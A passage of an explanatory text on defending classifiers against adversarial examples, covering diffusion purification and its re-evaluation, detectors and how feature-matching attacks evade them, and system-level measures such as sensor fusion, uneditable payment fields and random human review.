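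DiffPure is random and runs a network many times in a row, and both features can mask gradients. An attack has to average over many random runs and compute the gradient back through every cleaning step, which takes a lot of memory. The first evaluation used an approximation to avoid this. In 2023 Lee and Kim attacked the actual cleaning process, averaged over repeated runs, and found robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 roughly 20 percentage points lower than the first evaluation had. Purification still helped, but it no longer matched adversarial training.

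Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model also produced the 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet. That result comes with a proof, though for smaller changes to the input, because the prediction is a vote over many independently noisy copies. Classifying a single cleaned copy offers no guarantee.

### Detecting adversarial inputs

A defender can also add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, without changing the classifier. Detectors use differences between altered and real images, for example in the values inside the network or in how the scores change when a little noise is added.

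The attacker then has to fool the detector as well, and she can use the same tools. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues recommend an attack that often removes the need to model the detector at all. The attacker picks an ordinary image x* from another class and searches for a perturbation that minimizes

‖ h(x + δ) − h(x*) ‖, with δ within the budget,

where h gives the values at some layer inside the network. If she succeeds, the altered dog looks to the later layers almost exactly like a real photograph of, say, a ship. A detector that examines those values finds nothing unusual, because it would have to reject the real ship too.

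A detector also flags some ordinary images, and defenders can lower that number only by letting more altered images through.

### Measures around the model

A system can also limit the harm from a classifier that remains easy to fool by using information the attacker doesn't control. In an invented example, stickers hide a stop sign from a car's camera on 80% of drives, and the car has a map that lists 95% of stop signs. If the car stops whenever either the camera or the map shows a sign, it misses the sign on 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, of drives. But the car will also stop when a false sign fools the camera or when the map lists a sign that has been removed.

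If the maker required both sources to agree, the car would reject most false signs but miss the real sign on 81% of drives. The rule for combining the sources therefore determines whether a second sensor helps against hiding attacks or appearing attacks, and the maker has to decide which error is more dangerous. Spatial memorisation, which uses the car's earlier pictures as a second source, makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. A second camera adds less protection than a map or a radar, because a pattern that fools one camera may well fool both.

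For records such as payments, the equivalent defence is a field the customer can't edit. Such fields stopped nearly all the attacks on payments in the IEEE-CIS dataset, but they work only while attackers can't control them. A fraudster who buys a stolen account, for example, also gets its long, harmless history.

Human reviewers notice things that a classifier ignores, such as odd stickers on a sign or an income that doesn't match a payslip. However, companies usually send them only uncertain cases, so they miss the mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. Checking some cases at random catches some of these. If reviewers check a random 1% of accepted payments, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one of 200 altered payments that a fraudster gets through. Like monitoring for similar queries, random checks mostly catch people who attack repeatedly, because someone who needs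 to fool the model only once has a 99% chance of avoiding review.
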